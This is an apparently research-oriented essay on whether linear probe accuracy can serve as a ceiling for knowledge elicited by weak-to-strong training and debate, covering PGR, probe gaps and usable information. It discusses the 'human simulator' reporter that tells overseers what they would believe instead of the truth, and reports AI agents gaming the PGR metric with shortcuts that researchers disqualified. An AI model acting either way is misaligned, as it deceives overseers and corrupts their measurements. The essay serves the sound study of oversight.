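# Probe accuracy as a ceiling for knowledge elicited by oversight and weak-to-strong training

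## Oversight, weak-to-strong training and linear probes

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better at a task than its supervisors. Developers shape today's language models largely through human judgement. People write sample answers or pick the better of two replies, and training pushes the model towards what they approve. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Otherwise, they may reward mistakes, and they cannot tell from the answers alone whether these reflect all of the model's knowledge.

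Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, illustrated the difficulty with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of text about illnesses and remedies, but it tended to respond to health questions the way a random internet user would. It gave worse advice than it could have, and there was no obvious way for someone with less knowledge of illness than GPT-3 to find out how much worse.

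Cotra proposed "sandwiching" to study such cases while experts can still check the result. Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the results.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version on two sets of multiple-choice questions, with existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial was small, with 100 questions per task and results from four participants on each. The paper's definitions are useful beyond this trial. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task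 if a small or moderate intervention, such as adding a few worked examples to the prompt or fine-tuning (further training on data from the task), makes it perform well. They call a model misaligned on a task if it is capable in this sense but still does poorly when simply asked to do the task.

### Latent knowledge and the human simulator

Latent knowledge is information a model has that would let it answer correctly, whether or not it does. Elicitation means getting the model to use or report that information, by training it, prompting it or reading its internal states. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained why training alone might fail to elicit this knowledge.

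In their example, an AI system operates the machinery of an imaginary vault to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast footage, and the system searches for actions whose footage they would like. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. To forecast that footage accurately, though, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering, even though the footage doesn't show it.

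A natural remedy is to train an extra output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. The trainers use only scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that the reporter will also answer truthfully in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would give the right answers in training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of the scene into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two give identical answers whenever people are right, so the training data cannot favour either. They differ only in scenes that fool people, which are the scenes where a reporter is needed. If the trainers' labels contain errors, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those errors.

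This argument is about what could happen, since Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that hold up in the worst case and do not claim to know which reporter ordinary training would produce. A supervisor's approval is no evidence that elicitation has succeeded, because a human simulator would earn that approval too. To measure success, at least in the experiment, the researcher needs true answers from another source.

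### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made the problem testable by putting a small model in the human supervisor's place. The work came from OpenAI, and its design has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the weak supervisor label questions on which it did not train. In the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and took its predictions on the other half as "weak labels", some of them wrong.
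3. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the fine-tuned ceiling, which Burns and colleagues gloss as "everything the strong model knows".

The student might learn to imitate its supervisor, including the supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, plain training on the weak labels should produce this result. But a large pretrained model may already represent the task well, so that the weak labels only need to indicate which task the trainers intend. The student would then answer correctly even where its supervisor's labels were wrong.

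Performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the two reference points:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor accuracy}}{\text{fine-tuned ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor accuracy}}$$

PGR is 0 when the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling. Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 72% and the fine-tuned ceiling 80%. The student has covered 12 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.6. If the larger model could actually reach 84%, the student would have covered 12 of 24 points, and the PGR would be 0.5. Underestimating the model's knowledge makes the supervision look better than it was, so the method used to obtain the ceiling matters a good deal.

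Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested three settings: 22 language datasets converted to binary classification, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling, in which it had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person would prefer. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. On the language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap under naive fine-tuning (plain training on the weak labels). In chess, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The reward modelling result matters most for current practice because developers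 use reward models to train assistants.

An added term in the training objective, the confidence loss, improved the language results. Ordinary training penalises the student for departing from the weak label. The modified loss also penalises it for departing from its own prediction, rounded to a definite yes or no:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f})$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two predictions; $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ the weak label and $\hat{f}$ the student's rounded prediction. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. As $\alpha$ rises, the loss penalizes a confident student less for disagreeing with its supervisor. With this loss, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap between itself and its GPT-2-level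 supervisor. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR across datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, but smaller students did slightly worse with it than without it.

The experiments also bear on the human simulator. Students picked up their supervisors' errors. On the language tasks, PGR was 15 percentage points higher when Burns and colleagues used the true labels to stop training at the best point than when training ran to the end, but a real supervisor would not have those labels. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors, because a small model's errors may be hard for a large model to imitate, while human errors could be easy to imitate for future models trained on vast amounts of human writing. The students' pretraining text, written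 by people, also probably contained much of the relevant knowledge, which would have made that knowledge easier to elicit.

These figures date from 2023, and later work has gone well beyond them in one setting. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on two small open Qwen models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and reached a PGR of 0.23 at predicting chat preferences. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. When the researchers applied the agents' best method to new tasks, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. One of the agents' leading methods gave no significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

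A high PGR can also occur without elicitation. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same study, report that the agents found ways to do the mathematics and coding tasks that used neither the weak labels nor the strong model's latent abilities. On the mathematics questions, for example, the most frequent answer was often the right one, and an agent instructed the student to choose it. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Judged by PGR alone, they would have passed as successes, because PGR measures the student's accuracy regardless of how the student achieved it.

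### Activations and linear probes

We can estimate what the model knows by fine-tuning a copy of it on true labels, or by examining the internal states of the unchanged model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Each layer builds on the output of earlier layers, and the last step converts the final activations into a score for every possible next token. Information can therefore be present in the middle layers without affecting the model's answer.

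A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on those activations while the model's own weights stay frozen. The usual choice is logistic regression. If $h$ is the list of activations for one token at one layer, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to turn the sum into a probability. Training the probe adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant. A weighted sum can compute little by itself, so a successful probe suggests that the model had already done most of the computation and represented the result in a form the probe could read.

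*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model behaviour, trains probes in a typical way. The experimenter gives the model each question twice, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, and records the last token's activations at every layer. For each layer, the experimenter then trains a probe, here a logistic regression, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe that does best on a development set, a batch of questions reserved for such choices, is then applied to separate test questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which studied models trained to err on cue, also fitted one probe per layer, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples where a dataset had that many. Separate test questions are essential because one token's activations can contain thousands of numbers,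 and a probe with so many weights to adjust can match its training labels by chance.

Probe accuracy is the share of held-out questions that the probe classifies correctly. To calculate it, the experimenter must choose a cut-off, usually a probability of 0.5. Many studies also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which needs no cut-off. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

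Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three incorrect answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct answer scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies four of the six answers correctly, an accuracy of 67%. If all six scores kept their order but were above 0.5, the probe would label every answer correct. Its accuracy would drop to 50%, while its AUROC would stay at 0.89. Comparing a probe's AUROC with a model's accuracy can therefore show a difference that comes only from the choice of measure.

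### Debate

In weak-to-strong training the supervisor labels each question unaided. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to make the supervisor's task easier. Two models, or one model playing both parts, argue for and against a proposed answer and criticise each other's arguments. A judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and decides. The hope is that a person who could not have found the answer can still recognise a bad argument once an opponent has pointed out the flaw. Bowman and colleagues note that prompting a model to play the two sides only approximates the scheme, because the full version trains the debaters against each other. They also warn that a debater on the wrong side has an incentive to present the most convincing case for a false answer. The usual result of a debate experiment is the share of questions the judge decides correctly. When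 the judge is wrong, we cannot tell from that figure whether the debaters lacked the answer or had it and failed to get it across.

### The probe gap

A probe offers a way to separate those two cases. Stated accuracy is the share of questions that the model's own output answers correctly, and the probe gap is probe accuracy minus stated accuracy on the same questions. If a probe classifies 80% of the test questions correctly and the model answers 68% of them correctly, the probe gap is 12 percentage points. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) uses this subtraction for models that answer questions about images of documents, and takes the probe from whichever layer scores highest:

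$$\text{Gap} = \max_{l} A_{\text{probe}}(l) - A_{\text{response}}$$

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes trained on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to pick the correct option were consistently more accurate than the models' own answers. A second set of probes, trained to predict which option the model would choose, were even more accurate, often exceeding 90%. The activations thus carried a signal for the correct answer and a stronger one for the answer the model gave. The paper treats a correct prediction from the first set of probes as a sign that the model has the knowledge in linearly accessible form.

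The proposal for oversight extends that reading to models that have been through weak-to-strong training or debate. A researcher trains a probe on such a model's activations with true labels and treats probe accuracy as the measure of what the model knows. The probe gap then measures what the oversight failed to elicit. Logistic regression on stored activations takes far less compute than fine-tuning a large model to estimate the ceiling. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so some of the resulting accuracy may be new learning, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged.

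The proposal can be challenged on both the ceiling and the gap. The linear probes that Burns and colleagues trained on true labels were less accurate than their fine-tuned ceiling, so probe accuracy can fall below what a model can do. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered YES on every trial and so scored exactly 50%. A successful probe would have shown a wide gap, which might have suggested that the model was keeping its knowledge out of its output. But the knowledge had reached the output, where the model's fixed preference for YES obscured it. The output margin, the difference between the model's scores for YES and NO, already ranked valid items above invalid ones at 0.887, with no probe and no training.

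## Which quantities to compare, and when a probe can be a ceiling

The size of a probe gap depends partly on choices unrelated to the quality of the oversight, such as whether the experimenter takes activations from the model before or after weak-to-strong or debate training. Training changes the weights and therefore the activations, which may make the right answer easier or harder to read with a linear probe.

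What a probe's accuracy measures also depends on its training labels. A probe trained on true labels shows how well a linear readout can do when the correct answers are available for training. A probe trained on the weak supervisor's labels is itself a small weak-to-strong student, so its accuracy reflects the supervisor's mistakes as well as the model's activations. If the experimenter has true labels for easy questions only, the result also depends on whether a readout that works on easy questions generalizes to hard ones. Only a probe trained on true labels for the questions of interest is a candidate for a ceiling. Burns and colleagues point out that nobody will have true labels for tasks that people cannot evaluate, so this comparison is useful only in experiments where true labels are available.

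To measure the model's output, the experimenter can let it write free text and look for an answer, but the text may not contain one. A forced choice avoids this problem by taking the permitted answer token with the highest score. The output margin also shows how close the model came to giving the other answer.

The probe and the student should also be trained on the same kind of questions. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models trained on weak labels, the best method's students were tested on an unfamiliar kind of preference data and fell 5.45 percentage points short of a strong model trained on true labels for that data. Weak labels accounted for only 0.23 of those points, and the rest came from the change of domain. A probe trained on the test domain would outperform a student trained elsewhere by a similar margin, and it would be a mistake to blame the weak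 supervisor for that gap.

### Three gaps

Let $S$ be the stated accuracy of the model after oversight training, $P_0$ the accuracy of a probe on the original model, $P_1$ the accuracy of a probe on the trained model, and $C$ the fine-tuned ceiling. All four are measured on the same test questions, and both probes are trained on true labels.

| Gap | Formula | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
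| Trained-model gap | $P_1 - S$ | What a linear probe can still read from the trained model and the model does not say |
| Original-model gap | $P_0 - S$ | What a linear probe could read before oversight training and the trained model does not say |
| Fine-tuning gap | $C - S$ | How far training under weak supervision falls short of training on true labels |

Suppose that $S$ is 72% and $C$ is 80%, as in the earlier example, and that the probes score 78% on the original model and 74% on the trained one. The trained-model gap is 2 points, the original-model gap 6 and the fine-tuning gap 8. A gap of 2 points looks like nearly complete elicitation, but probe accuracy itself fell by 4 points during training. A student that learns to imitate its supervisor may stop representing the true answer in an easily readable form, and the trained-model gap then shrinks because there is less left to read.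 The original-model gap includes that loss:

$$P_0 - S = (P_1 - S) + (P_0 - P_1)$$

The trained-model gap is still the right one for detecting a human simulator, which would have a high $P_1$ and a low $S$. The original-model gap is less suited to this because it compares two different networks. If oversight training teaches the model something new, $S$ may rise above $P_0$ even though the model still does not report everything it knows.

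The fine-tuning gap compares two copies of one model whose training differs mainly in the labels, so it is the most direct measure of how much the supervisor's errors reduce the student's accuracy. But it doesn't show whether the student represents the right answers and fails to give them, or whether training never led it to work them out.

### A recovered share with the probe as reference

If probe accuracy replaces the fine-tuned ceiling in the PGR, the formula becomes

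$$R = \frac{S - W}{P - W}$$

where $W$ is the weak supervisor's accuracy and $P$ the probe's. The original model should supply $P$. With $W$ at 60%, the figures above give $R = 12/18$, or 0.67. A probe on the trained model would give $12/14$, or 0.86, so a training scheme that made the right answers harder to read would get a better score for doing so.

The ordinary PGR in this example is 0.6. The two ratios are related by

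$$R = \text{PGR} \times \frac{C - W}{P - W}$$

so whenever the probe falls short of the fine-tuned ceiling but still beats the supervisor, a positive PGR turns into a larger $R$.

If the probe reached only 70%, $R$ would be 1.2. A value above 1 means the student beat the probe. The student may be using information that a linear probe cannot read, it may have learned something during training, or the probe may have had too few labels. None of these explanations would show that oversight had elicited everything the model knew.

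The standard ratio can also exceed 1. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper on weak-to-strong generalization, says only that PGR usually lies between 0 and 1. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) uses the same ratio with a copy of the student trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling, and explicitly allows for students that exceed it. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the best method's students beat the ceiling models, which were trained on true labels, by an average of 0.11 points when training and test data came from the same domain. A fine-tuned ceiling comes from one training run, and another run may do better.

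$R$ is undefined when the probe and the supervisor are equally accurate. If the probe is less accurate than the supervisor, $R$ can still be computed, but it is meaningless. For example, with $W$ at 60% and $P$ at 55%, a student that improves to 72% gets an $R$ of $-2.4$, while a student that drops to 50% gets 2.

A small positive denominator is nearly as bad, because sampling error can dominate it. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), which uses PGR to measure how much of a strong model's ability an attacker can transfer to a weak one, computes the ratio only for tasks on which the strong model leads by at least four standard errors. With 1,000 test questions and accuracies of 60% and 63%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, assuming the two results are independent. Under the four-error rule, we would calculate $R$ only if the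 probe led by at least about 9 points. The differences $S - W$ and $P - S$ remain usable when the lead is too small for the ratio, and it is safer to report them even when the ratio is included.

### Matching the measures

All the terms in a gap or a ratio must use the same measure. For example, in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the probe on the model that always answered YES had an accuracy of 0.898 against a stated accuracy of 0.500, a gap of about 0.40. In AUROC, the probe scored 0.964 and the output margin 0.887, a gap of about 0.08. Subtracting the stated accuracy from the probe's AUROC gives 0.46, which is larger than either gap and has no clear meaning because it mixes two measures.

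Both of the matched comparisons are legitimate, but only the accuracy gap includes the cost of a badly placed cut-off between YES and NO.

With ties counted as half, the AUROC of a bare YES/NO answer is the average of its accuracy on true items and its accuracy on false items. On a balanced test set, this equals the stated accuracy. Calculating an AUROC from the bare answers would therefore not solve the problem, because the probe would still have the advantage of a graded score. If the probe's result is an AUROC, the model's output needs a graded score too, such as the margin.

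### From the activations to the answer

Take a model that must answer YES or NO in a single token, with no reasoning beforehand. Let $h$ be its final activations at the position where it answers, after the last rescaling step. The model computes one weighted sum of $h$ as the score for YES and another as the score for NO, and a forced choice picks the higher. The output margin is therefore

$$m = u \cdot h$$

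where $u$ is the difference between the two sets of weights, and the answer is YES when $m$ is positive. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* states this as a proposition. Since the answer depends on nothing except $h$, anyone who has $h$ can reproduce it. Now consider the best possible decoder of $h$, meaning the best rule of any kind for guessing the true answer from these activations. One available rule is to copy the model, so the best rule must be at least as accurate as the model.

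This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which computing something from data cannot add information about a third quantity. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, express it through conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about one quantity when another is known. If $Y$ is the true answer, $s$ the scores of the candidate answers and $a$ the answer given, then

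$$H(Y \mid h) \le H(Y \mid s) \le H(Y \mid a)$$

Computing scores from the activations, and then an answer from the scores, cannot reduce uncertainty about the truth.

The inequality does not show where a given error arises. In a counterexample from the same paper, the correct label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the activations contain it. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score equal to the label minus 2, which is $-2$ or $-1$. It therefore always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the activations gives the correct label in every case the model gets wrong, but the label can also be read from the second score, which is $-1$ only when the label is 1. So a probe can be right wherever the model is wrong even when all the information has reached the output scores.

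A linear probe can be a ceiling only when it reads the final activations $h$ at the answer position and is compared with the same model's forced choice on the same prompt. The margin that decides this choice is a weighted sum of $h$, so a linear probe with suitable weights could make exactly the same choices as the model. The most accurate linear classifier of $h$ is therefore at least as accurate as the model's forced choice. A trained probe may be less accurate than that classifier, because logistic regression works from limited data and minimises log loss (a penalty based on the probability it gave to the true label) rather than the number of errors.

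Outside this setting, a linear probe's accuracy is not an upper bound. The probe usually takes one token's activations at a middle layer, while later layers can also use information from other tokens and combine it nonlinearly. Suppose two activations each take the value 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the correct answer is YES when the two values differ. No linear classifier can get more than three of the four combinations right, but one more layer of the network could get all four. This is one reason a fine-tuned model can be more accurate than a linear probe on the same model, as Burns and colleagues found.

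The obvious remedy is a more powerful probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommend exactly that. If the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between activations and labels (the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label), then every probe gives a lower bound:

$$I(Y; h) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid h)$$

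Here $H_q$ is the average log loss of the probe $q$. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should always use the best one they can train, however complex.

But the same paper shows why the quantity this search leads to is of little use. It considers BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of activations. Under the mild assumption that no two words in different contexts get exactly the same activations, the sentence can in principle be reconstructed from its activations, so they carry exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about BERT.

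In oversight, an unrestricted decoder could recover the question from the model's activations and solve it without using anything the model has learned. If the wording of a question determines its correct answer, the best possible decoder scores 100% on any network whose activations preserve the wording, including one with random weights. The true upper bound is then the same whether or not the model has learned anything about the subject.

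A probe that reads activations at the end of the question also may not be a ceiling for a model that reasons before answering. Each token the model writes passes through all the layers and can draw on the earlier steps, so the final answer can depend on computation done after the point where the probe read the activations. Similarly, someone asked to multiply two four-digit numbers may not know the product when they finish reading the question, but can work it out a minute later. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the model that always said YES reached 90.2% accuracy when it could reason first. This was about as accurate as the probe on its activations without reasoning, and well above the 81% that its margin allowed with a fitted cut-off. According to the paper, this is consistent with reasoning tokens adding computation.

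A decoder with unlimited resources could do the same reasoning, but it would again be solving the task from the input. We could also probe the model after its reasoning, just before it answers. The data-processing argument would then hold again, but the probe would measure what the model has worked out by that point, which may be much more than it had represented at the end of the question.

### Usable information

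A linear probe can therefore understate what a model knows, while an unrestricted decoder can overstate it by adding the decoder's own knowledge. We can make the choice between them explicit by defining information relative to an observer with limited abilities. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) motivates such a definition with encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, intercepted messages carry a lot of information about an opponent's plans, because an observer with infinite computing power could decrypt them. But an observer who cannot decrypt them learns almost nothing.

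The definition starts from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of rules that the observer may use. Each rule $f$ takes an input $X$ and returns probabilities for the possible values of $Y$, and the observer always has the option of ignoring the input. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average log loss that any rule in the family can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right]$$

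The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in this loss that comes from seeing $X$ instead of no input at all, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

For a yes/no question with both answers equally common, an observer who sees nothing has a loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe brings the loss down to 0.4 bits, the activations contain 0.6 bits of information that a linear observer can use. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information.

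When the family of predictors is restricted, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Decryption does this for a human reader, and a language model's layers can do the same for a linear observer, although the layers add no Shannon information to the text of the question. Probing can therefore be understood as measuring usable information. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue, in reply to Pimentel and colleagues, that estimating mutual information was never the goal, and that a probe trained to minimise log loss estimates $\mathcal{V}$-information. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds for such estimates, and for simple families the error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

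But $\mathcal{V}$-information sets a limit only for decoders in the chosen family, here the linear readouts of one list of activations. The rest of the model is not in that family, so the limit is not a ceiling for it. In the example with two activations, a linear observer can use 0 bits, while an observer who can also multiply the two values together can use the full bit from the same activations. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes the information. On this view, a linear probe tests whether the answer is present in linear form, and a negative result does not rule out other forms.

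Held-out probe accuracy is better described as a lower bound on what is decodable. If a linear probe classifies 78% of new questions correctly, then the best linear decoder does at least that well, apart from sampling error, and so does the best decoder in any larger family that includes the linear ones. This holds only if the experimenter chose the layer without looking at the test questions, because picking the layer that scores best on them inflates the measured accuracy. The fine-tuned ceiling is also a lower bound, since it shows what one training run achieved, and other runs or methods could do better.

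How loose the bound is depends partly on how much data the probe is trained on. $\mathcal{V}$-information assumes that the observer has found the best rule in the family, however many examples this takes. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines a measure of what an observer can extract after a given number of examples. This measure can be negative, because a probe trained on too few examples may overfit so badly that it would predict better without the activations. With unlimited data, and under certain technical conditions, it converges to $\mathcal{V}$-information. Experimenters should therefore train the probe on increasing numbers of examples. If accuracy is still rising at the largest number, it understates even what a linear readout could do.

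The same framework suggests a better comparison than subtracting one accuracy from another. Suppose that a probe and a model's answers are each right on 80 of 100 questions, and both are right on 65 of them. The probe gap is zero, yet on 15 questions the probe is right and the model wrong. Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, measures what the activations add to something the experimenter already has. One decoder sees only a baseline, a second sees the baseline and the activations, and the difference between them is the result. With the model's output scores $s$ as the baseline, this gives

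$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid s) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid s) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid s, h)$$

A positive value means that the activations contain usable information that the same family of decoders cannot get from the scores.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tried a related test on Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. The model had to recall which of six words in its prompt belonged to a given name. They trained one decoder on the final activations and another on the scores of the candidate words, and compared them on the 193 test questions that the fully trained model got wrong. They detected no advantage for the activations. This is weak evidence, because the decoders had only 20 training examples per word and performed close to chance. The activation decoder was right on 14% of those questions and the score decoder on 18%, while random guessing would be right on about 17%.

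The evidence is stronger in models that generate human movement by removing noise step by step, which Ghorbani (2026) studied in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*. At each step, the model computes an estimate of the finished movement from its activations. A fifth of the way through, a linear probe on the best layer of one model explained 84% of the variance in the final movement's balance, while a linear probe on the model's own estimate explained only 72%. This apparent hidden knowledge disappeared when Ghorbani allowed nonlinear decoders and tuned them equally carefully on both sides. The estimate then explained 89% of the variance and the activations 86%, and adding the activations to the estimate gained nothing. The one clear exception was the speed at which jumping bodies fall, where early activations added about 8 percentage points of explained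 variance to the best readout of the estimate. This advantage faded as the model approached the finished movement.

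## What probes showed in the weak-to-strong experiments

The experiments that introduced weak-to-strong training also tested linear probes. Burns and colleagues suspected that weak supervision works best when a task is already salient to the strong model, meaning that it stands out in the model's existing representations. They used linear decodability as one possible measure of salience. If a linear probe could nearly match the best available solution, researchers could search for elicitation methods among linear probes instead of the much larger set of all possible changes to a network's weights.

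Burns and colleagues compared five procedures on a subset of their language tasks, all binary questions on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. Every probe was a logistic regression on the strong model's final activations.

| Fine-tuning of the strong model | Labels for the probe | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Weak | Below 72% |
| None | True | 72% |
| On weak labels | No probe | Below 78% |
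| On weak labels | True | 78% |
| On true labels | No probe | 82% |

The paper gives numbers only for the three procedures that use true labels. For the other two, it reports that weak labels did worse than true ones and that the student fine-tuned on weak labels was noticeably less accurate than the 78% probe.

A probe trained with true labels on the original model's activations was 10 points less accurate than the model fine-tuned on true labels. Burns and colleagues conclude that, for most tasks, the final activations do not represent the best solution in fully linear form. Fine-tuning the strong model on weak labels first made the probe 6 points more accurate, closing 60% of the gap. The strong model had not been trained on any true labels before the probe was fitted.

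The fine-tuned models also answer through a linear readout. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the layer that scores every possible token with a two-output linear layer, initialized with the model's own weights for the tokens "0" and "1". The 82% model and the 72% probe therefore both take weighted sums of final activations, and the difference between them comes mainly from what fine-tuning changed in the layers below. The student's own answer and the 78% probe are also linear readouts, and both use the same activations. This is the only setting in which the best linear probe is at least as accurate as the model's forced choice, and the trained probe did beat the student.

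### The original model's probe as a ceiling

Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60% on these tasks and its student scores 75%. These two figures are invented, but the three reference points are the averages that Burns and colleagues report.

| Reference | Accuracy | Reference minus student | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the original model | 72% | −3 points | 15/12 = 125% |
| Probe on the student | 78% | 3 points | 15/18 = 83% |
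| Fine-tuned ceiling | 82% | 7 points | 15/22 = 68% |

The student seems to have recovered 125% of what the model knew if the original model's probe is the ceiling, but it has recovered about two thirds against the fine-tuned ceiling.

A researcher who gets a result of 125% can at least tell that something is wrong with the ceiling, but would not see this with a slightly worse student. A student with 71% accuracy would recover 11 of 12 points (92%) by the probe's measure, and the supervision would look almost perfect. By the ordinary PGR, the student would have recovered 11 of 22 points (50%).

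Training the probe on the student's activations avoids the negative gap, but the probe's accuracy then depends on the training it is used to evaluate. In these experiments, weak supervision raised that accuracy by 6 points. A training scheme that made the right answers harder for the probe to read would lower it and make the gap look smaller.

The 10-point shortfall is an average over some of the tasks, for models from 2023, and applies only to probes on final activations. A probe on the best middle layer might have scored above 72%. The shortfall is evidence that a true-label probe can score well below the accuracy a model can be trained to reach, but adding 10 points to other probes' scores as a correction would be a mistake.

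### Two readings of the 78%

One explanation for the 78% is that the student represents more right answers than it gives. Its inner layers would distinguish true from false on questions where its output layer, which learned from the weak labels, repeats the supervisor's mistakes. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the student's would then measure knowledge that weak supervision failed to elicit.

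The other explanation attributes more of the probe's accuracy to the true labels it was trained on. Fine-tuning on weak labels may have rearranged the activations so that features relevant to the task became easier to separate. For example, one feature might track the true answer and another the supervisor's typical errors. A probe trained on true labels would learn to use the first and ignore the second. But the student may contain nothing that identifies the first feature as the correct one, and without true labels nobody would know which feature to use.

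Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson had found something similar in 2023 when studying spurious cues, which are features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. According to Burns and colleagues, that work showed that a model fine-tuned on biased supervision can have surprisingly good linear representations of the intended concept even when its outputs are very biased. For example, a classifier trained on photographs in which nearly all the cows stand on grass may learn to answer "cow" whenever it detects grass, while its activations still distinguish cows from other animals. A new linear readout trained on photographs with varied backgrounds could then recover the distinction.

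This makes the 78% less surprising, since ordinary training on flawed labels can cause a mismatch between features and output. It doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the new readout in the cow example also depends on better labels than the model had.

Burns and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then finding it with a weak-to-strong method designed for linear probes. The second step would have to work without true labels, whereas the 78% accuracy came from a linear probe trained on these activations with true labels. That accuracy is a target for such a method, but it isn't yet evidence that one exists.

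In another experiment, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's label as an opinion and asked what the model thought. The students could then copy the supervisor without any skill, and they mostly did. Average PGR was 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. These students would make a good test case because they come close to the human simulator, which answers as its supervisor would. Burns and colleagues don't report a probe trained on true labels for these students. An accurate probe would show that the right answer was still readable, while a poor one would suggest that training to copy had also degraded the representation.

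### When the student is also a probe

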